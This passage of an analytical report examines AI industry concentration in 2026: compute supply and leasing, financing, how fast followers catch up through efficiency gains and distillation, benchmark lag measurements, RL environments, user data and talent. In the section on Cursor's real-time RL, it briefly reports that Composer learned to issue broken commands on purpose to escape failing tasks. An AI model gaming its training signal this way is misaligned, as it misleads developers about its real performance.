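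The Colossus 1 lease didn't force SpaceXAI to give up frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI after the lease. That is more than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025.

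At prices like these, a company that owns chips but earns little from its models has a strong incentive to rent the chips to a developer whose models earn more. I expect this to concentrate computing power among the developers with the most revenue, even when their rivals own the data centres.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the supply

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of the total, but the share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. After t years, their share is

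20% × (4/3)^t.

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The result is very sensitive to the growth rates, as the table shows.

| Growth of the two leaders per year | Growth of the world total per year | Share after three years | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 47% | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 82% | 2.9 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 35% | 7.6 |
| 3× | 3× | 20% | never |

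Slower growth in the world's computing power now looks more realistic. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. If that continues, the total in operation will soon grow at about the same rate. Judging by their spending, the leading developers are probably increasing their computing power by a factor of three to four a year.

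The two companies are unlikely to reach 80%. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory used about 16% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If those laboratories kept that share while the two companies held 80%, only 4% would remain for SpaceXAI, every Chinese developer, and all the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Google and Meta would also have to rent out most of their other chips. The leaders will probably face competition for chips well before they reach the formula's limit.

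After that they can grow only about as fast as the total. According to Epoch AI, quadrupling every year from then on would require the world to more than double its AI investment annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even without annual quadrupling, progress would continue, since chips keep improving and developers can train new models with the computing power they have.

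### Limits on chips, power and capital

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks on production in 2025, so more logic-die factories alone would have done little to raise output. Supply is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. That is more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

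Data centres also need electricity. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, and its internal forecast for 2027 is above 10. In its filing, Anthropic warned that permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages could delay grid connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports. These obstacles make sites that already have permits and a large grid connection valuable. Anthropic has spread one programme over five such sites so that construction can proceed in parallel.

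Capital seems to be less of a constraint, at least for the leading companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, which was still too little to meet demand. Investment on this scale already takes most of their operating profits. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips, under a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

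The largest part was $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the supported debt and 8.5% on the unsupported part. The supported debt has a lower rate partly because it is also repaid first.

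A developer without a large supplier behind it would probably have to pay something like the higher rate, if it could borrow at all. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which might rent chips to such a developer, fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors worried about debt, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. So capital may limit the number of developers even while the leaders can raise it easily.

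### How many developers the supply can support

OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025, and the five largest developers together used somewhat less than half. If half of all capacity had been available for frontier development, there would have been room for four or five developers of OpenAI's size.

That number is falling. OpenAI's plans imply that it will have roughly four times as much computing power by the end of 2026, while the world total is likely to grow 2.5 to 3 times. OpenAI's share would then be 15% to 17%, and the same half of the total would support about three developers of its size. The leading group in the December census also has three members, but the match is partly coincidence because the estimate depends on how much capacity goes to other uses.

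A developer can get close to the frontier with less computing power than the leader has. The chip supply would support nine or ten developers at a third of OpenAI's scale, which is about where SpaceXAI was at the end of 2025. The Chinese developers are only a few months behind on some measures, even though US export controls restrict their access to chips. Chip supply therefore allows far fewer developers to match the leader's spending than to stay within about six months of the leader.

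The effects of a slower buildout would depend on its cause. If a shortage of memory or power meant that the world's computing capacity only doubled in 2027, while OpenAI still tripled its own, OpenAI's share would rise to between 22% and 26%, which leaves room for about two developers of its size. Google would keep the chips it owns, and developers with long contracts would have first claim on much of the rest. Newcomers would lose out, as would anyone renting chips that the owner can take back on 90 days' notice.

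If customers or investors pulled back instead, the leaders would have to slow down too. Computing power would become cheaper to rent, so followers could take up the spare capacity, and the number of frontier developers might hold steady or rise. Developers with large fixed commitments would be in danger. Anthropic has about $70 billion due within 12 months, but it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised another $81 billion by going public, so it could probably survive a bad year.

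Computing power currently appears to be in short supply. Rental prices for chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term capacity in the autumn. If a slowdown began under these conditions, it would be more likely to reduce than increase the number of developers at the leader's scale.

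## How followers catch up with leaders

Z.ai was only seven months behind the leader in the August 2026 data, though it has a small fraction of the leader's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Developers like these are fast followers, which reproduce frontier capability some months later at lower cost. They can do this because the cost of producing a given capability keeps falling, and because ideas, outputs and sometimes whole models pass from the leaders to everyone else.

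### The falling cost of matching a model

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

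If the cost of training falls at the same rate, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost

$1 billion × 2^(−t/8)

to match after t months. That is about $350 million after a year and $125 million after two.

Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together, the two trends halve the cost about every six months (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6 halvings per month).

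| Assumption | Halving time | Cost after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, slow end of the interval | 14 months | $740 million | $550 million | $300 million |
| Algorithms, central estimate | 8 months | $590 million | $350 million | $125 million |
| Central estimate plus cheaper chips | 6 months | $500 million | $250 million | $63 million |
| Algorithms, fast end of the interval | 5 months | $440 million | $190 million | $36 million |

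A follower that waits two years saves most of what the leader spent, but one that waits six months still pays around half. Falling costs alone therefore can't explain how developers with a tenth of the leader's compute stay no more than about six months behind.

These rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, not later steps such as fine-tuning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of a four- to eightfold efficiency gain each year, which would halve the compute needed for the same performance every four to six months, but its uncertainty intervals range from no gain to tenfold. Chips don't always get cheaper either; rental prices rose in 2026.

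Developers with little compute may also gain less from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without certain innovations. The innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could explain to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data.

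In their experiments, the older architecture needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. If those extrapolations are right, a follower with hundreds of millions of dollars would still get most of the benefit of algorithmic progress, but a university laboratory wouldn't.

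### Fast following and the price of DeepSeek V3

Goldstein and Salib argue that the eight-month halving and diminishing returns to compute keep the market open to competitors. Since a much larger training budget makes a model only somewhat better, a follower can offer a model nearly as good for much less. They imagine a nineteenth-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A few years after the first company built its line, a rival could build another cheaply and compete on price. In AI, they say, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet.

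Their main example is DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. It outperformed GPT-4 and cost an estimated $5.576 million to train, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek (2024) calculated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips accounts for 96% of the total.

The $5.576 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and experiments, and the calculation omits salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3 after pretraining, and the figure doesn't appear to include the cost of creating that model. If final runs made up 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at the developers Denain and Wu studied, its research and training compute for V3 cost between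 $24 million and $56 million.

Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs on top of its published training costs, and that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. The first point is fair, though dollar figures from different methods are hard to compare. Training compute is easier to compare, and in Epoch AI's data V3 used about a sixth as much as GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months later. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would fall to about a sixth in that time. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but the trend explains most of the reduction.

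DeepSeek released V3's weights for free, so a competitor could earn little by training a similar model. A follower that wants to stay a few months behind the frontier has to produce a better model every few months, and each one requires new research.

V3 was also further from the frontier than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. On the ECI as of October 2025, V3 scored about the same as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but eight points below o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released the same month.

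### How ideas spread

Developers used to learn of many advances from each other's published research, but the leaders now publish much less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

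Followers can often catch up without knowing the details of a leader's method, because once they know that something works, they know where to put their effort. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative.

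The leaders benefit from this exchange too. They can read DeepSeek's detailed papers. Although some researchers leave OpenAI for Mistral, others leave poorly equipped universities for the companies with the most compute. Copying also takes time, because even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

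### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, more clearly helps followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation can require much less text than pretraining. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation saves a follower more compute when it copies a narrow skill than when it copies a wide range of abilities. On one mathematics benchmark, distillation from R1 reduced the pretraining compute a model needed by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that across a wide range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, which narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it. The evidence for this estimate is thin and comes partly from comparing OpenAI's "mini"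 models with the larger ones they imitate.

Distillation also works poorly for very small models. R1 scored 80% on AIME, a competition mathematics test. Of the models distilled from it, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. Even after distillation, a follower probably has to do its own reinforcement learning, because a model seems to need its own trial and error to reason well in many settings.

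An open-weight release removes the cost of training for anyone who only wants to use the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within about a year, so open releases can spread capability very widely. But downloading a model doesn't make someone a frontier developer, because they would still need compute and researchers to produce the next one. The supply of open models also depends on a few companies that sometimes change their minds. Meta argued for open weights in 2024 and later moved towards closed releases, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after R1's success.

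Theft could spread capability faster than any other route. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or terrorist groups might steal a model's parameters. The thief would have a frontier model immediately, without paying to train it. It would still need chips to run the model, and it wouldn't learn from the parameters how to build a successor. Unless it could do frontier research or steal again, it would fall further behind with every new release.

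### How far behind the followers are

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

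Governments have also started measuring the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. The table lists backward-looking lags.

| Measured by | Models and date | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, October 2025 | ECI | 3 |
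| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall capability | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
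| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The average for Chinese models is probably higher than the open-weight figures because it includes the early years, when Meta made the best open models and Chinese developers were further behind.

The measured gap between followers and leaders depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 was about five months behind the leaders on one index and a month and a half behind on another. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the second index, and that it did not adjust for the difficulty of each benchmark.

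Followers look weaker on private tests, whose questions they can't see. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models took 4 to 6 months to match closed models' earlier scores on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This fits the census, where the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened after Artificial Analysis switched to more private tests.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Some of the private benchmarks were only partly private, and few had results for every important model, so the analysts had to judge which results to include. Testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty setups at those companies may have lowered some scores. Even so, developers probably train towards public tests, and the lag on ordinary work could be larger than on either kind of benchmark.

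Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. The 17-benchmark comparison found that it had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that followers were catching up faster. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed models of each period, which was 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 to 6 months for agents.

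Much of this disagreement comes from how each analysis treats R1. In the 17-benchmark comparison, R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests after 4.3 months. On the composite score that Cloutier and colleagues used, R1 fell 12 points short, so they measured the lag up to DeepSeek's release of an improved version in May 2025. With so few catch-up periods to compare, a decision like this can reverse the trend, so neither result is a good basis for a forecast.

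A leader considering how long it could pause before a follower caught up needs the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. This tends to be longer than the time since the leader passed the follower's level. The average gap on the ECI in early 2026 was eight points. A follower that improves by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, would need about seven months to gain those eight points, even though the leader had passed the follower's level only four months earlier. scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would take 9 to 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

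Cybersecurity shows why the two lags differ. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on AISI's shorter tasks. But some of the largest jumps in capability that AISI has seen came in April, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models. We can't tell from a four-month lag how long followers will take to match jumps that large.

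Measuring from release dates can also understate the lead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They suggest that Anthropic may have had Mythos for 114 days before it released the related model Fable 5. If followers release their models sooner after training than the leader does, the leader's advantage is months longer than the table shows.

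### Why leaders stay ahead as costs fall

Efficiency gains also help the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, by which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which every developer gets better performance for the same money. Together, these effects let more developers reach the old frontier while the leader moves beyond it. If efficiency doubles, for example, a follower with $100 million can train a model that used to cost $200 million, but a leader with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $2 billion.

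A simple model shows how long the resulting lag should be. Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, and both increase theirs by a factor of G each year, the lag in years is

ln R / ln G.

With a tenfold gap (R = 10), the follower is 27 months behind if nobody increases training compute and efficiency improves at the rate Ho and colleagues found (G = 2.8). If both developers also triple their training compute every year, G rises to 8.5 and the lag falls to 13 months. If distillation also cuts the gap by a factor of four, R drops to 2.5 and the lag is about five months.

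Five months is close to the measured lags, but this is weak evidence for the model because the factor of four is only one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold". The calculation is more useful for showing how much a follower may depend on the leader. If the leader stopped distillation completely, by keeping its best models internal or selling them only to chosen customers, the lag would eventually grow from five months to 13. The model assumes that leader and follower improve at the same rate, which may stop being true once AI systems do most of the research.

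The leader can increase R as well. Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders have raised their investment faster than others, keep many of their discoveries secret and sometimes design their own chips. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much so far, but thinks it could widen as American companies finish much larger data centres.

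How much the lag matters to customers depends on the task. Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a better model adds almost nothing and followers catch up completely. On other tasks, a model is of little use until it reaches a threshold, and the first developer to reach it may have the market to itself until others follow. Goldstein and Salib's argument works well for tasks with a ceiling. For tasks with a threshold, it implies a series of short monopolies, and the same few developers could hold all of them.

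### Why the two numbers can move in opposite directions

Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to expect many developers a few months behind the frontier, but not at it. Copying and distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but to overtake, it has to discover something first or use its compute better, and experiments are expensive. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, produced the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage of compute does push followers to find efficient methods, and they lose less when a gamble fails, but none has yet taken the top score on the ECI.

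The number of developers at the frontier depends mainly on how many can pay for as much compute and research as the leader. The number of developers a few months behind depends on how quickly costs fall, how freely ideas spread, and whether the leaders sell access to their best models.

Easier following can therefore reduce the number of leaders. In the earlier entry model with a given fixed cost, annual customer spending of $100 billion supported five developers with fixed costs of $4 billion each. If followers took $30 billion, the remaining $70 billion would support only four (√(70/4) ≈ 4.2). Open-weight models are already heavily used. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which serves them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

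Goldstein and Salib think it is healthy for leaders to lose some profit to followers, because the loss pushes leaders to innovate again. They also cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that firms innovate less when competition stops them from profiting from their innovations. If followers could match every new model within weeks, few companies would spend billions to be first.

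If the leaders stopped selling their best models to the public, followers would lose a source of training data and might fall further behind, from five months to a year. A census limited to developers within six months of the leaders would then include fewer of them, even if as many as before were competing for first place.

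## Data and talent

Leading developers also get training data from how customers use their models. Some lawyers and economists worry that this could leave the market to one developer. Talent might have a similar effect, because researchers like to work where the computing power is.

### The user-data loop

A developer can record a user's request, the model's answer and what the user did next. Training on these records may improve the model, and a better model attracts more users, who generate more records. Korinek and Vipra call this a data feedback loop. It resembles the network effect that helped Facebook grow but is less direct, because a ChatGPT user gains nothing from another person joining until OpenAI trains on that person's data.

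Narechania argues that the loop favours whichever company is first. Goldstein and Salib quote Narechania's claim that the first application in a market gets "more recent and more relevant training data" from its customers before any competitor does. A rival could raise enough money to train a model and still have no customers to learn from.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose each doubling of a developer's data adds one point to the quality of its model. A leader with 10 million records is 3.3 points ahead of a rival with one million. The gap stays the same if both double their data, but it shrinks to 0.9 points if both buy the same 10 million extra records, because the leader only doubles its data while the rival's grows elevenfold. Korinek and Vipra cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that the loop can even favour the firm that is behind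 if returns diminish fast enough. They also think user data isn't the main source of improvement.

### Learning from built environments

Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that the benefit of extra user data shrinks and probably turns negative at some point. They cite OpenAI's trouble with flattery in GPT-4o in April 2025 as a sign that too much training on users' preferences makes a model less useful. They also argue that, because of reinforcement learning, progress now depends on engineers who can build good virtual environments, and that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

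One of these environments might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with hundreds of tasks such as making a table of revenue by region. The model tries each task many times, and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. This description comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed or corresponded with 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI.

A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since training needs both outcomes to compare. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may drop the task and look for harder ones. The leader therefore has to keep paying for new tasks, while a follower can still train on tasks the leader has dropped.

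### What developers buy and build

The table combines prices from Barber and Denain with Chinese prices from 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data companies.

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | $2,400 |
| Record of a user's behaviour (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–$440) |
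| Record of a complete piece of work (China) | 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |

Exclusive rights to an environment or task cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

Developers can also make tasks themselves. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated method that starts with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It keeps those that make a failing test pass and meet some other conditions, which leaves 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source. Buying that many tasks at the prices above would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

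Other subjects need human experts. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency doctor who asks a model the questions patients and physicians would ask, then grades its answers against criteria she and other doctors have agreed on. She works through Mercor, which supplies AI developers with tens of thousands of experts.

These purchases are small next to the cost of computing power. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions a year, though growing quickly. Even $1 billion would be about 2.5% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026)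 reports that Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. Together, those developers paid Mercor about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the same months.

It would also be hard for one developer to corner the supply. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, and think Anthropic buys from over a dozen of them partly to keep prices down. When Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, then one of the biggest data suppliers, other developers mostly switched from Scale to suppliers such as Surge and Mercor so that Meta couldn't see what they were ordering. OpenAI is building its own team to reduce its dependence on outside suppliers.

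Followers can buy from the same companies. Forbes estimates that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though that figure covers much more than environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments contributed greatly to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

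Data can also leak. In March 2026 a hacking group claimed to have stolen four terabytes from Mercor. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports an alleged asking price of $1 million, less than Mercor pays its experts in a day. The amount of useful training data in the files is not public. Kannegieter concludes that compute gives the United States a more durable advantage than specialised data does.

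Good data is harder to get than these prices suggest. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers have started testing whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, after finding real faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. A developer needs people who can tell good tasks from bad ones, so some of the difficulty in getting good data comes from a shortage of skilled staff.

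### Do records of real work restore the advantage of scale?

Goldstein and Salib's reply is weakest where users do the kind of work that developers want models to learn. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, trains its Composer models on live sessions as well as in simulation, rewarding them according to how users respond. It does this because, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a programmer is harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Cursor takes about five hours to collect billions of tokens, update the model, check for regressions and release the new version.

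In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to survive in the customer's code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. So the model learned something from real users that it hadn't learned from simulations, but not very much. Repeated updates could add up to more, although Jackson and colleagues don't report a long-run total. The model also learned to cheat by sometimes issuing a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor was discarding sessions with broken commands instead of penalising them.

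Cursor's success doesn't fit either side of the argument well. Kourabi and Patel say user data let Cursor and its competitor Windsurf train competitive models without a frontier developer's resources. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents by June 2026. User data was evidently useful, but it helped a newcomer compete with the leaders, which is the opposite of what Narechania predicted. Cursor also started from Moonshot's open weights and did most of its training in simulated environments.

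If the loop were strong, the developer with the most users should also be pulling away. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, yet OpenAI is now behind Anthropic. This could be because programmers' sessions provide more useful data than ordinary chats, and Anthropic had more programmers. Second Thoughts described Claude Code as the almost undisputed leader among coding agents in late 2025 and early 2026. But OpenAI narrowed the gap within a few months, when a strong loop should have widened it.

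The feedback loop may get stronger as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits. Goldstein and Salib also accept that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. They imagine a model learning electrical work by watching video and directing a person who does the manual tasks, and ask whether that person would be a customer or a paid teacher.

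In China, developers already pay for such records. 硅星人 reports that a founder with a profitable AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was going, and the friend advised giving up the product and selling the data. Ten thousand behavioural records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million at the prices in the table. A developer with few users can afford that, if companies with more users are willing to sell.

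Google is the most likely exception. It owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, can see how hundreds of millions of people use them, and has made them harder for others to copy by limiting automated access. Kourabi and Patel think Google will eventually train Gemini on this behaviour, and that internal politics is the main obstacle. Web text is becoming less open too. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites in one sample blocked OpenAI's data-collection software. Companies with their own platforms lose less from this.

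### Why staff both concentrate and spread capability

It takes years to learn to build frontier models, so higher pay can't quickly produce more people who know how. Korinek and Vipra explain that these people gather at the leading companies because they need computing power to do their best work and because they learn from one another. A newcomer usually has to hire from the leaders and pay people extra to move. But every leader also trains its future competitors, because staff who leave take their experience with them.

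Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of staff for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They multiplied the number of contributors by the time each probably spent on the model and by typical pay (a median of $330,000 a year). Pay for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, or 19% to 33% if company shares are excluded.

These models date from 2020 to 2023, and staff's share of costs has probably fallen since, because spending on compute has grown quickly. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. For staff to make up 29% of the total, research pay would have had to reach about $2.4 billion in those six months, enough for nearly 15,000 people at $330,000 a year or about 4,800 at $1 million.

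Meta made the best-known attempt to buy talent. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other important staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some of them took leading positions in Meta's new Superintelligence group. Scale had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but the deal drove away much of its business.

Many researchers have left to found companies instead. The table lists some of the most prominent.

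| Company | Founders' background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | Leads the field in December 2026 |
| Character.ai (2021) | Google | Gave up its independence in a 2024 deal with Google |
| Inflection AI (2022) | DeepMind | Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff in 2024 |
| Adept (2022) | OpenAI, Google | Made a similar deal with Amazon in 2024 |
| xAI (2023) | Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI | Reached the top three within 17 months, then fell back; now part of SpaceX |
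| Mistral (2023) | Google DeepMind, Meta | 16 months behind the leader |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | OpenAI | First model on the ECI in July 2026 |

Of the seven companies in the table, only Anthropic has ever had the top score on the ECI. The true success rate is lower than that, because the table leaves out lesser-known companies. Experience at a leading developer is enough to start a serious company, but most such companies haven't stayed near the front. Anthropic also had investment and chips from Google and Amazon.

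### Rich companies that fell behind

Computing power alone does not determine which developers have the best models. At the end of 2024, Google DeepMind had access to about twice as many H100-equivalents as Anthropic, and Meta had about 20% more than Anthropic, yet Anthropic went on to develop better models than either. A year later Anthropic had more computing power than Meta, but by then it could pay for it with revenue from its models.

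In May 2026 Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, judged that Meta, xAI and Google were getting little for the billions they spent on models. Newman blamed dysfunction and constant changes of leadership at Meta, and saw no obvious reason to think the company would ever produce a leading general-purpose model. xAI was losing important staff and couldn't make use of its first giant data centre. Google, which had invented much of the technology, was the biggest surprise. Its many existing products seemed to get in the way. Some engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them stop using Claude.

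Part of this judgement was soon out of date. In April, xAI had begun working with Cursor, and in July, as SpaceXAI, it released Grok 4.5, the first model they trained together. The model scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked fourth, ahead of Google's best, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. Google briefly took first place in the autumn with Gemini 4 Carbon and is now third. Newman's view of Meta has held up better. Meta was about six months behind in August, and its best model later scored 15 points lower than Anthropic's.

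There are three plausible explanations for why these companies fell behind.

**Tacit knowledge** is practical skill that people learn on the job and rarely write down, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong. If the companies lacked this, hiring the right people should have helped quickly. SpaceXAI's progress with Cursor fits that explanation, since it took only about three months. But Cursor also brought user data and a popular product, and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of new chips, so it is impossible to tell how much of the progress came from the people. Meta's experience suggests otherwise, since it still wasn't at the front fourteen months after hiring Wang.

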